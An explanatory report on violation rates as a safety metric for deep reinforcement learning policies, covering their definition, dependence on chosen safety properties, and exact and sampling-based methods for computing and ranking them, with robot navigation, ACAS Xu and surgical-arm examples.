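# Violation rates as a safety metric for choosing and training neural network policies

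## What is a violation rate, and why was it proposed?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network receives an observation, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase its reward. The finished network is a policy, a function from observations to actions. Researchers usually judge a policy by its average reward or by its success rate, the share of test runs in which it completes the task.

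A violation rate is the fraction of inputs on which a policy breaks a safety rule, out of all the inputs to which the rule applies. Three researchers at the University of Verona proposed it in 2020 because policies with nearly identical rewards turned out to behave quite differently in situations that tests seldom reach.

### From a safety rule to a verdict

Consider a wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map, and the rule "if an obstacle is close on the right, do not turn right". Before anyone can check a network against this rule, the rule needs numbers. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supply them for a simplified robot. Its network has four inputs, the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for a metre or more.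 It has two outputs, a score for turning right and a score for turning left, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. Suppose that 0.07 m is the smallest gap at which the robot, at top speed, can still avoid a collision by turning away. The rule then becomes:

*If the right distance is in [0, 0.07] and the other three distances are in (0.07, 1], then score(right) < score(left).*

The "if" part is the precondition, which defines a region of inputs, here a box with one interval per input. The "then" part is the postcondition, the behaviour that the rule requires everywhere in that box. Together they make up a safety property. With only two actions, "do not turn right" and "turn left" mean the same thing. If the robot can also go straight ahead, the postcondition requires only that the score for turning right be lower than at least one of the other two scores.

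Earlier verification work mostly checked whether a single output stayed within a fixed interval, such as whether a motor ever exceeds its speed limit. This suits a policy badly, because the robot takes the action with the highest score, and the size of that score matters little. Corsi and his co-authors therefore wrote their properties as comparisons between outputs.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and determines whether any input in the box breaks the postcondition. It checks the whole box by mathematical reasoning instead of trying examples. Its verdict is SAT (satisfiable) or UNSAT (unsatisfiable), terms from logic, where a formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes it true. The user normally gives the verifier the precondition and the *negation* of the wanted behaviour, so an input that satisfies both is a counterexample. In this report, SAT therefore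 means that a violation exists and UNSAT means that none does.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses SAT and UNSAT in this sense. The 2021 paper reverses them, using SAT to mean that the network respects the property and UNSAT to mark the unsafe part of the box. The two conventions are easy to confuse because Davide Corsi is an author of both papers and the formulas look much alike. The symbol for the postcondition can also mislead readers, since in the 2023 paper it usually stands for the unwanted behaviour rather than the required one.

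A violation rate is based on checking each decision separately. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification because it leaves out how the environment responds to the action. A violation in this sense is a bad decision, which may or may not lead to a collision.

### The definition

Write f for the policy, P for the precondition and Q for the required postcondition. Then:

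*violation rate = volume of {x in P : f(x) breaks Q} / volume of P*

*safe rate = volume of {x in P : f(x) satisfies Q} / volume of P = 1 − violation rate*

Volume means area when the network has two inputs. When it has more, the volume of a box is the product of its side lengths. In practice, the two rates add up to one only if the tool has classified every part of the box.

Suppose the robot's policy obeys the rule except when the gap on the left is also narrow, below 0.2, in which case it turns right. The violating inputs are those in the box with a left distance between 0.07 and 0.2. They span the full length of the box's other three sides, so those sides cancel out and the violation rate is 0.13/0.93, or about 14%. This rate covers only inputs that meet the precondition. The box takes up just 5.6% of the full input space (0.07 × 0.93³), and the violations take up 0.8% of that space.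 Reporting the 0.8% would make the policy look far better, but readers would learn little from it about what the robot does when there is an obstacle on its right.

A computer can also lay a grid over the box and count points:

*violation rate = number of grid points in P that break Q / number of grid points in P*

Marzari and colleagues define the rate in this second way. They argue that using a grid makes no practical difference because computers store only a finite number of decimal digits anyway, and that their methods would also work without a grid, given a verifier that handles continuous inputs. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues based the grid step on the precision of the robot's laser scanner. The two ratios agree closely when the step is small compared with the unsafe regions. But a very thin unsafe region can lie entirely between grid points, in which case the grid gives a rate of 0%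 while a verifier working on continuous inputs still returns SAT.

The 2023 paper illustrates the count with a network small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The property requires that the output not be negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input (1, 0) produces −5, so a verifier can return SAT and stop after finding this one counterexample. With a grid step of 0.01, each input takes 101 values and the square holds 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The output is negative at 8,951 of them, a violation rate of 87.7%. From the counterexample alone, we could not tell whether the network fails in only one corner of the square or, as it does here, across most of it.

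Something similar happens with more realistic networks. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and its 45 networks are a standard benchmark for verifiers. Each takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible advisories. A low score marks the preferred advisory. One property requires that when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself, the score for "clear of conflict", the advisory that no action is needed, is never the highest of the five. The property fails on 34 of the 45 networks. A verifier returns SAT for all 34, which doesn't show which of them is worst. For one of these networks, Marzari and colleagues established with 99% confidence that at least 2.35% of the precondition violates the property. This amounts to at least 23,547 grid points, compared with the single point a verifier returns.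 The percentage is the better figure because the number of points depends on the step of the grid.

The violation rate is the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the box violates the property, so every input in the precondition carries the same weight. In the small example, about nine of every ten points drawn from the square will break the property. But a robot does not encounter inputs uniformly, since some combinations of distances come up constantly in a given building and others never do. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), who introduced the metric in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, acknowledged that states within an input area are not equally likely to appear and that the rates do not account for this.

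For tasks with several properties, the 2020 paper averages the violation rates. A policy with rates of 0% and 20% on two properties therefore scores 10%, the same as a policy with 10% on each. The two policies may not be equally safe, depending on what the properties protect against, so the separate rates are useful too.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) adapt the violation rate under the name "Adversarial Rate" in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also compute it for subregions of the input space to map where the unsafe inputs lie. When the inputs are continuous, they interpret the "number" of violations as the portion of the input space that violates the property.

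### Why reward was not enough

The 2020 paper addressed the problem of choosing which version of a policy to put on the robot. A single training process yields many versions, and late in training many of them score about equally well. Corsi and his co-authors argued that total reward was not enough to choose between them, and they proposed the safe rate and the violation rate as further criteria. They called their method "semi-formal" because it estimated the range of each output by sampling inputs, whereas a formal verifier would prove bounds.

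They tracked the safe rate alongside reward or success rate on three tasks, with five training runs for each. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), steering a TurtleBot3 robot to a target without a map, and moving a robot arm. In the navigation task, the success rate climbed and stayed high, but the safe rate dropped after many successful epochs. They report that around epoch 25,000, training was moving the network toward shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. The success rate could not show this change because a robot that passes close to an obstacle and still reaches the target counts as a success.

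The same curves show that the safe rate can mislead when used alone. It was high at the start of training, before the policies had learned anything, which the paper attributes to agents that stayed still or hovered near their starting position. A robot that hardly moves breaks few rules about obstacles, but it isn't useful. The metric should therefore be used alongside a measure of performance, as its inventors intended.

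The following year, the same three authors made the violation rate their main metric. Their 2021 paper, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, replaced sampling with interval arithmetic in a tool called ProVe. It also gives the clearest demonstration of why the metric was proposed. Corsi and colleagues trained policies for aircraft collision avoidance and selected six that all reached the maximum reward. They checked each policy on two properties: never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right. The violation rates ranged from about 50% down to about 5%. Because they chose the six from a larger pool to span that range, the result shows that policies with equal rewards can differ this much, but not how often they do.

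A policy can break a rule on half the relevant inputs and lose no reward, partly because reward accumulates only over the states the policy visits. The 2021 paper shows this on CartPole by plotting the states that occurred over 10,000 episodes beside the states in which the policy broke a safety property. The violations were in states the cart rarely reached. The paper gives this as the reason to look beyond testing, since tests would most probably miss those states and the errors could then appear after deployment. One could also conclude from the plots that the violations may almost never matter, if the policy almost never reaches those states. Which conclusion is right depends on how closely real operation resembles the test runs, which the violation rate does not measure.

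### Why a verdict was not enough either

Formal verification was the obvious alternative to testing, and several good verifiers existed by 2020. They worked best on narrow input regions with a precisely known target behaviour, but writing such properties takes detailed knowledge of the environment. Corsi and his co-authors in Verona preferred broad common-sense rules, like the one about the obstacle on the right. Such a rule has a large precondition because it has to cover a huge variety of situations, and hardly any trained network obeys it on every input. The verifier therefore nearly always returns SAT, which doesn't help in choosing between candidate networks, whereas the percentage of inputs on which each network breaks the rule still can.

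The argument assumes that a policy may sometimes break the rule. Corsi's doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), separates soft constraints, which a policy may occasionally ignore if that helps it do the task, from hard ones, such as not driving straight into an obstacle. It reserves formal checks before deployment for hard constraints, yet it presents the violation rate as part of those checks. A truly hard constraint would require a rate of zero. A rate of 5% is useful for ranking policies, but it does not certify that a policy meets such a constraint.

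By 2023, Marzari and colleagues had stated the idea as a problem in theoretical computer science, which they called #DNN-Verification (the "#" marks a counting problem). Their problem covers neural networks in general. Other groups had already done quantitative analysis of binarized networks, a restricted type that works with two-valued numbers. Those results did not carry over to ordinary networks, because converting an ordinary network into a binarized one does not in general preserve its violations.

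The paper lists five uses for the count. Three need only the number itself:

- model selection, that is, ranking policies that have all received the verdict SAT;
- guiding training, for instance by minimising the number of violations as training proceeds;
- estimating the probability of an unsafe action.

The other two uses also require knowing where the violating inputs are. In shielding, a guard blocks the unsafe action whenever such an input comes up. The other use is to add those inputs to the training data. Estimating the probability of error is the most doubtful use, because the ratio weights all inputs equally and so gives that probability only when inputs are drawn uniformly from the precondition. Model selection needs less accuracy, since a ranking can be right even where the percentages are poor forecasts.

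Counting violations is at least as hard as finding one, which is already NP-complete, and the known exact methods can take exponentially long as networks grow. On a grid with a step of 0.01, two inputs give 10,201 points, while the twelve inputs of the 2021 navigation task give about 10²⁴. The 2023 paper classed the counting problem as #P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in #P, the standard class of counting problems. Marzari's doctoral thesis of February 2026, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, keeps the same definitions but claims only that the problem is #P-hard, which does not require it to belong to #P. Most practical work relies on estimates. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) took up the proposal to guide training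 with a violation value, which they compute from samples.

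## How far does the number depend on the safety properties chosen?

A violation rate is the fraction of the inputs covered by a safety property on which the policy violates it, so the rate depends on which inputs the property covers. Take the rule "if an obstacle is close on the right, do not turn right", and a policy that turns right on 40% of the inputs with a right distance below 0.05 and on none between 0.05 and 0.10. If the property covers right distances in [0, 0.05], the violation rate is 40%. Widening the interval to [0, 0.10] doubles the volume of inputs covered without adding any violations, so the rate falls to 20%, even though the policy is the same and the robot is just as likely to hit something.

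The choice of safety properties can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a second policy turns right on 10% of the inputs below 0.05 and on 50% of those between 0.05 and 0.10.

| | Precondition [0, 0.05] | Precondition [0, 0.10] |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 40% | 20% |
| Second policy | 10% | 30% |

Which policy is safer depends on whether turning right at a distance of 0.07 is dangerous, and that depends on the robot. A violation rate such as "5%" therefore means little without the property it was measured against.

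### Broad rules and narrow ones

The problem is smaller for narrow properties. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe the typical precondition for these as a small neighbourhood around one known state, just wide enough to allow for sensor noise. A policy may well behave the same way throughout such a region, so a yes/no verdict is informative. Writing these properties takes expert knowledge. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) classes the ACAS Xu properties as domain-specific, meaning they depend on what the inputs are presumed to represent.

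Corsi and colleagues use the term "behavioural properties" for broad rules that take less expertise to write. They used two, whereas the ACAS benchmark has fifteen properties. Hardly any network obeys such a rule everywhere, so a violation rate is more useful here than a pass-or-fail result. But the designer also has the most freedom with these properties in choosing the range of inputs to check.

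*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) gets a graded result another way, by putting an adjustable threshold into the property. If the drone is above its target line by at least some distance, the network must always pitch it down. The critical distance is the smallest distance for which verification succeeds, and a smaller one indicates a controller that keeps closer to the line. For the first robot policy above, the equivalent figure would be 0.05 whether the box ended at 0.10 or elsewhere, as long as the policy made no further errors inside it. However, a single violation far from the line would greatly increase the critical distance, though it would hardly affect a violation rate.

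### What an average can hide

Most tasks have several safety properties, and researchers usually combine the violation rates into one figure. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) adds up the rates for three navigation rules, which cover obstacles in front, on the left and on the right. In a simulated arena with fixed obstacles, the policies trained with a violation penalty had the lowest sum, 1.11. For policies trained with a limit on collisions instead, the three rates add up to 1.17 (the paper prints 1.21). These policies had lower average rates for obstacles in front (0.19 against 0.23) and on the left (0.43 against 0.46), but a higher rate for obstacles on the right (0.55 against 0.42). Someone who cared most about head-on collisions would rank the two methods the other way round, at least on this measure (the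 policies trained with a collision limit also reached the fewest goals).

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained policies for a simulated surgical robot arm. The task comes from partial nephrectomy, the removal of part of a kidney. The arm must approach a tumour hidden under fat, grasp the fat and lift it out of the way. The policy receives the gripper's state, the positions of the arm's tip and its current target, and the distance between them. At each step it moves the tip 0.5 mm in either direction along each axis, or leaves it where it is.

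The researchers drew a safe workspace around the task and wrote eleven properties, each covering one limit. Five apply while the arm approaches the tumour and six while it lifts the fat. The limits keep the arm away from hard structures such as the ribs and the spinal column, but don't cover contact with nearby soft tissue.

Pore and colleagues trained all the policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. One policy earned reward only for getting closer to its target. Another also lost 1 point whenever the tip left the workspace or the arm touched an organ, a large penalty when the ordinary reward stays between −1 and 0. They also checked this penalised policy after 400 of about 800 epochs, and three policies whose penalty covered only some of the properties.

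| Policy | Mean rate on penalised properties | Mean rate on the others | Mean rate on all eleven | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for all eleven | 3.1% | – | 3.1% | 24.4% |
| No penalty | – | 27.0% | 27.0% | 91.4% |
| Penalty for all eleven, early version | 39.3% | – | 39.3% | 100% |
| Penalty for the first three | 0% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 100% |
| Penalty for the next three | 4.8% | 25.2% | 19.7% | 100% |
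| Penalty for the last five | 0.3% | 27.7% | 15.2% | 86.7% |

(The first two columns follow from the individual rates that the paper reports.)

The penalty cut the mean violation rate from 27% to 3.07% with almost no loss of performance, since the arm exposed 41% of the tumour's surface on average with the penalty and 42% without it. But the 3.07% comes entirely from two of the eleven properties, which have rates of 24.4% and 9.4%. The higher rate is for the limit on the side of the spinal column, where an error could do great harm. Pore and colleagues point out that the average hides this and suggest weighting the properties by importance. The abstract's claim that formal analysis "guarantees safety with high confidence" is hard to reconcile with a 24.4% violation rate next to the spine.

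Easy properties also lower the average. All six policies had violation rates of 0% on two of the limits. Leaving those two out raises the fully penalised policy's mean to 3.8% and the unpenalised policy's to 33%. Adding more limits that no policy breaks would lower both means again.

### When the properties are also the training target

The three partly penalised policies violated the properties left out of their training much more often than those included in it, and some of them more often than the unpenalised policy did. The policy penalised for the first three properties violated another on 100% of the relevant inputs, compared with 29.8% for the unpenalised policy. The policy penalised for the next three also reached 100% on a property it had not been trained on, compared with 11.3% for the unpenalised policy. Pore and colleagues write that the partly penalised policies had no violations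 on the properties used to train them, which is nearly right, though their results include rates of 14.3% and 1.6% on two such properties.

Pore and colleagues suggest that a policy may compensate for one restriction by moving unsafely in another direction, though they say this needs further investigation. The paper reports one rate per policy and property and doesn't show how rates varied across training runs, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the pattern. Rates also fell on some properties that a policy wasn't trained to satisfy. The policy penalised for breaking the first three limits had a violation rate of 0% on one such property, compared with 75% for the unpenalised policy.

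The choice of properties determines which policy looks best here. On the first three limits alone, the policy trained on exactly those limits has a violation rate of 0%, while the fully penalised policy averages 8.1%. Across all eleven limits, the fully penalised policy does much better than the other.

The choice of properties matters more as it becomes easier to train networks towards written properties. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method for optimising networks towards a wide class of them. If a designer trains a policy on some properties and then reports its violation rate on the same ones, a low rate shows that the training succeeded on those properties, but it is no evidence about hazards that nobody wrote down. Holding some properties back from training and reporting their violation rates separately would be a better check.

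The size of the precondition affects training too. Marchesini and colleagues got better policies from a penalty computed over a box covering every possible target position than from one computed over a box of fixed width around the unsafe state. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) collects properties during training, and its experiments suggest this can catch borderline cases that hand-written rules miss.

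### Inputs that no real room would produce

A box gives each input its own interval, as if the inputs were independent, but sensor readings are related to one another. In the rule that Marchesini and colleagues use for an obstacle ahead, the middle of eleven laser beams reads between 0 and 0.05, and the other ten can take any value from 0 to 1. If the beams are 18 degrees apart, as on the TurtleBot3 in the 2021 paper, a flat wall 0.05 ahead would give a reading of about 0.053 on the two beams next to the middle one. In the box, both of those beams read below 0.10 in only 1% of inputs. A chair leg could produce a single close reading, but in most rooms the other ten readings would still be related.

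The surgical policy is an even clearer case, because one of its inputs is the distance between two positions that it also receives. If a box lets the positions and the distance vary independently, the distance doesn't match the positions in almost every input the box contains. When Pore and colleagues mapped the violations, they varied one coordinate of the arm's tip and the target distance separately. Most violations combined a low coordinate with a large distance. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the two values stayed close to a straight line and the policy rarely met a violating state. Pore and colleagues call these violations "non-intuitive" and attribute them to the values sampled for the other inputs. Impossible combinations of position and distance might be another reason.

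The same difficulty arises outside reinforcement learning. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that counterexamples to properties covering all inputs are often unlike anything in the data and so "of little value". *VeriFlow* (2024) addresses this by training a second model to estimate how typical an input is, and can then restrict the precondition to, for example, the most typical 1% of inputs.

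That remedy is harder to apply to policies, because a policy influences which states it meets. If each policy's precondition contained only the states typical of its own runs, their violation rates would have different denominators. A fairer filter would use one set of plausible inputs for all policies, perhaps from a physical model of the sensor. Some odd inputs may also be worth keeping, since real laser scanners drop readings and pick up stray reflections. Filtering is even harder for policies with a memory. Marzari and colleagues note that a verifier may report violations for memory states that no actual history could produce.

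### Single decisions and sequences

Even a violation rate of zero on realistic inputs measures decisions only individually. According to the same survey, a policy can be sound at every step and still fail as small errors build up over a long run. For example, a robot that keeps turning right and then left in an open space breaks no rule about obstacles, but it never reaches its destination.

Properties can span several steps. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) chose a robot whose turning angle, 30 degrees, equals the angle between neighbouring laser beams. When it turns right, the readings shift by one beam and only one of the seven is new. The researchers could therefore tell the verifier how consecutive inputs are linked, and check for infinite loops. This method depends on the turning angle matching the beam spacing, and *Engineering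 Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the limited expressivity of properties among the challenges in verifying neural networks.

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) instead measures safety as the share of complete game runs (traces) that satisfy a property. It checked 43 properties on agents from seven training algorithms, and the agent satisfied the property on every trace in only 72 of the 301 combinations.

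The denominator remains a problem when runs are scored. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) monitored simulated robot arms in kitchen and tabletop tasks with ten rules about sequences, such as keeping a stable grip until release. It divides the number of violations by the number of "triggered events", the occasions on which a rule comes into force. These play the same role as a precondition, but count situations that actually arose. Collisions and unsafe contacts were the most frequent violations. On the larger of the two benchmarks, however, they were about as common per triggered event as failures to put an object down stably, a rule that came into force far less often. Cross-contamination ranked first by duration, because it lasts until the robot sanitises whatever is dirty. Its rate per triggered event was between 1.15 and 1.96, whereas a share of a box cannot exceed one.

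### Can task knowledge settle the matter?

Defenders of the metric can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that the precondition need not be arbitrary, because the robot's size and speed determine where an action becomes dangerous. The 0.07 m in the 2021 paper came from the robot's top speed, and Marchesini and colleagues measured their limit of 0.05 in a similar way. They argue that designers of safety-critical systems normally have this kind of knowledge, but concede that properties are hard to write for agents with unknown dynamics. For a simulated drone, they used properties generated during training instead of writing any by hand.

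The reply holds for the interval that matters most. In the opening example, if the robot needs a distance of 0.05 to turn away, the precondition should be [0, 0.05], which makes the first policy worse. But physics doesn't determine the other intervals. The 2021 example requires distances above 0.07 in the other three directions, while the 2023 rule allows obstacles on every side. Both are sensible ways to write "there is an obstacle close by", but they can give different rates for the same policy.

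*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to turn written requirements into properties that a verifier can check, though for conventional software rather than neural networks. Someone would still have to choose a number for a requirement that uses a word like "close". Huang and colleagues based their rules on a technical manual from the US workplace safety agency and on the federal food code. They also tested the rules on human demonstrations, had people audit a sample of the results, and varied the thresholds to see how much the results changed. Researchers who report violation rates could run a similar sensitivity check with little extra work, by recomputing the rates with a somewhat narrower and a somewhat wider box. A ranking that stays the same across these boxes is much more convincing than one based on a single box.

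### What two policies must share

Two policies can differ in architecture and training algorithm and still have comparable violation rates, because the rate depends only on which action each network picks for each input. The following have to match:

- **The inputs**, including their units, scaling and cut-off. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reuses a safety guard, verified in simulation, on a physical robot without checking it again, but only as long as the processed laser readings keep to the same bounds and scaling.
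- **The precondition**, with the same interval for every input and the same treatment of implausible ones.
- **The available actions.** A network that picked at random between two actions would break "never turn right" half the time. With five actions it would do so a fifth of the time, without being any more careful.
- **The set of properties**, and their weights if the comparison uses an average.

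Violation rates are hard to compare between robots with different top speeds. If each robot has a precondition based on its own stopping distance, the boxes differ, and so do the denominators of the rates. If both use the same box, it will be too wide for the slower robot or too narrow for the faster one. The rates can still show how often each policy errs where an error would be dangerous for that robot, but a small difference between them is not a good enough reason to deploy one policy over the other.

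## How precisely must the rate be known to rank two policies?

Suppose one policy breaks a rule on 20% of the relevant inputs and another on 10%. Estimates that are off by up to 4 percentage points still rank the two correctly, because the first estimate is at least 16% and the second is at most 14%. If the true rates are 2.2% and 1.4%, errors of that size can reverse the order. To guarantee the right order, the error on each estimate must be smaller than half the gap between the true rates.

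### Exact rates

Marzari and colleagues compute the exact rate by using an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in the box breaks the rule and whether any input obeys it. The rate is 0% if no input breaks the rule and 100% if none obeys it. If the verifier finds inputs of both kinds, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half. It ends up with boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the rate is the share of the original volume in the unsafe ones.

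On small random networks with two inputs, this took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours, which is unsurprising because the problem is #P-hard.

ProVe, the 2021 tool from Corsi and colleagues, uses interval arithmetic instead of a separate verifier. For each box, it computes an interval guaranteed to contain each output. Suppose the rule forbids turning right, and within a box the score for "right" lies in [2, 5] and the score for "left" lies in [6, 9]. "Left" always scores higher, so the policy never turns right in that box, and the whole box is safe. If the interval for "left" were [4, 9], the two intervals would overlap and ProVe could not classify the box. The policy might still never turn right there, because interval arithmetic usually overstates the range of an output.

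ProVe splits each undecided box in two and checks the halves, since smaller boxes give tighter intervals. The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can check many at once. Splitting stops at a minimum box size, and any box still undecided at that size leaves some uncertainty in the rate.

Marzari's thesis describes a faster version, ProVe_SLR, which tracks how each unit in the network depends on the inputs and so gets tighter intervals from the start. It computed exact rates for three robot navigation policies with nine inputs (28.0%, 25.6% and 20.9%) in between 3 and 4.5 hours each. A policy with 13 inputs took 5 hours 41 minutes.

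### CountingProVe and the ACAS Xu networks

Because exact counting was so slow, Marzari and colleagues also proposed CountingProVe, which returns an interval that contains the true rate with a stated confidence. They tested it on the ACAS Xu property from the first section, which the benchmark numbers as property 2. Their main table covers five of the networks:

| Network | 99% interval for the violation rate | Run time |
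|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| 2.3 | 1.23% to 4.21% | 241 min |
| 2.4 | 0.74% to 3.43% | 243 min |
| 2.5 | 1.67% to 4.10% | 240 min |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

All five intervals contain 3%, so the five networks could all be equally safe. About four hours of computing per network was not enough to establish a ranking.

The full results also do not establish the order of any two networks, though the runs took more than 130 hours in total. They list intervals for 34 networks, which form 561 pairs, and every interval contains the range from 2.35% to 2.50%.

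The networks do differ, however. ProVe_SLR later found exact rates for three of them:

| Network | CountingProVe interval | Exact rate | Time for the exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 4.3 | 1.30% to 3.61% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 5.8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min |

Network 5.8 violates the property on about 15 times as many inputs as network 4.9, yet the intervals for their violation rates overlap. In all three cases, the true rate is close to the bottom of the interval because of how CountingProVe works.

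CountingProVe cuts the box repeatedly, each time with about half of the sampled violations on either side, and keeps one side at random. After *s* cuts, the remaining piece contains 1/2^*s* of all the violations on average. This piece is small enough to count exactly, and the algorithm multiplies the count by 2^*s* to estimate the total for the whole box. It lowers the estimate slightly, by a factor of 2^−β, runs the procedure *t* times and keeps the lowest result as its lower bound. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, a single run overshoots the true rate with probability at most 2^−β. The lowest of *t* runs is too high only if all of them overshoot, which has probability at most 2^−β*t*. With the paper's settings, β = 0.02 and *t* = 350, that is 2^−7, or about 0.8%.

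For the upper bound, CountingProVe does the same with the safe inputs and subtracts the result from 100%. (Each end of the interval therefore has its own 0.8% chance of being wrong. Adding the two gives a confidence of at least 98.4% for the interval as a whole, slightly less than the 99% in the paper.)

The shrinking factor is about 0.986. It barely changes a violation rate of 2%, so the lower bound can be close to the true rate, but it lowers a safe rate of 98% by more than a percentage point. Keeping the lowest of 350 runs lowers the safe rate further. The upper bound is at least 1.4% on average, even for a network with no violations. These settings suit rates of 20% or 50% much better than the low rates of the ACAS Xu networks.

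Lower bounds alone cannot prove which of two networks has the higher violation rate, but comparing them can suggest a likely order. For the three networks above, that order is correct.

Speeding up the exact count inside CountingProVe shortens its run time. In Marzari's thesis, a version built on ProVe_SLR took 45 to 59 minutes to compute the lower bounds for these three networks, while the original took a little over two hours on the same computer.

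### Stopping once the order is clear

A method that keeps improving its bounds can stop as soon as the ranking is settled. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes an algorithm that splits the input space into boxes, much as ProVe does, but reports a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate after every round. The lower bound is the share of the space already proved unsafe, and the upper bound is the share not yet proved safe. The algorithm works on the largest undecided boxes first, because deciding those narrows the gap between the bounds fastest.

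These bounds hold with certainty rather than with 99% confidence, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which the paper does not address. The algorithm can also test a statement about several probabilities at once. The paper's main example is a fairness test of whether a network approves two groups of people at similar rates. "Policy A has a lower violation rate than policy B" has the same form if one treats the two policies as a single larger network. The algorithm would stop once A's upper bound fell below B's lower bound, even if both intervals were still wide, but it might never stop if the rates were exactly equal.

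The same approach can deal with some of the implausible inputs described in the previous section. Boetius and colleagues allow non-uniform input distributions and show how to restrict a box with linear inequalities. For example, a designer could require neighbouring laser beams to differ by no more than a certain amount and compute the violation rate over the remaining inputs.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports a further improvement on ACAS Xu property 2. Its method left a smaller gap between the bounds than ProbStar, a competing tool, in about the same time, while a branch-and-bound tool timed out on every network. Its rates are not comparable with CountingProVe's, because the paper counts a decision as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which makes it the preferred advisory, whereas Marzari and colleagues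 count the cases in which it has the highest.

### Random sampling

The simplest method is to draw inputs at random from the box, run the policy on each and count the violations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the error. For *n* independent samples and an error ε, with rates written as fractions:

*P(|estimate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)*

To get within 0.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, set ε = 0.005 and the right-hand side to 0.01. Then:

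*n ≥ ln(200) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 106,000*

The formula does not include the number of network inputs, so 106,000 samples work as well for the twelve-input navigation task as for a two-input square.

The CountingProVe intervals on ACAS Xu are 2.83 points wide on average. By the same inequality, about 13,000 samples would give a 99% interval of that width. Marzari and colleagues set CountingProVe to use 3 million samples on ACAS Xu just to decide where to make each cut, and 3 million samples from the whole box would give the rate to within 0.1 points.

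Marchesini and colleagues compared sampling with ProVe directly on their three navigation rules. They averaged the violation rates over ten versions of a policy saved at random points during training:

| Rule | ProVe | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in front | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.17% |
| Obstacle on the left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.63% | 73.65% |
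| Obstacle on the right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.67% | 73.68% |
| Mean | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.13% | 76.17% |
| Computation time | 157 s | 0.053 s | 0.056 s | 0.060 s |

With 100 samples, the mean violation rate was 76.00%, compared with 76.53% from ProVe. The difference is 0.53 percentage points; the paper's error of 0.69% is relative to ProVe's figure. Sampling was about 3,000 times as fast as ProVe, which made it practical to compute violation rates during training.

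One hundred samples are too few to give one policy's rate to within half a point. The mean is more precise because it covers ten models and three rules, and so rests on about 3,000 samples. The standard error of a single estimate from *n* samples, its typical distance from the true rate *p*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 76.5% and 100 samples, this is 4.2 points, and about one estimate in twenty will be off by more than 8. Averaging 30 such estimates reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points, which is consistent with the close agreement in the table. If two policies had true rates of 76% and 73%, 100 samples from each would put them in the wrong order about three times in ten. With 10,000 samples each, that would almost never happen.

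The remaining difference at 10,000 samples probably has another cause. The standard error of the mean is below 0.1 points, but the sampled mean is still 0.36 points lower than ProVe's, and it is lower on all three rules. The two methods may count slightly different things, such as in how ProVe handles the smallest boxes. A difference this small doesn't matter much for ranking, as long as both policies are measured the same way.

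### How many samples a ranking takes

Ranking requires only the sign of the difference between two rates. If the true gap is *g* and each policy gets *n* samples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong order to exp(−*ng*²/2). For a 1% risk of error, this gives:

| Gap between the true rates | Samples per policy |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 230 |
| 10 points | about 920 |
| 5 points | about 3,700 |
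| 1 point | about 92,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 9.2 million |

The six aircraft policies from the 2021 paper were at least 5 points apart, so fewer than 4,000 samples each would be enough to rank any two. The closest two of the three robot policies in Marzari's thesis are 2.4 points apart, so about 17,000 samples each would be enough to rank those policies.

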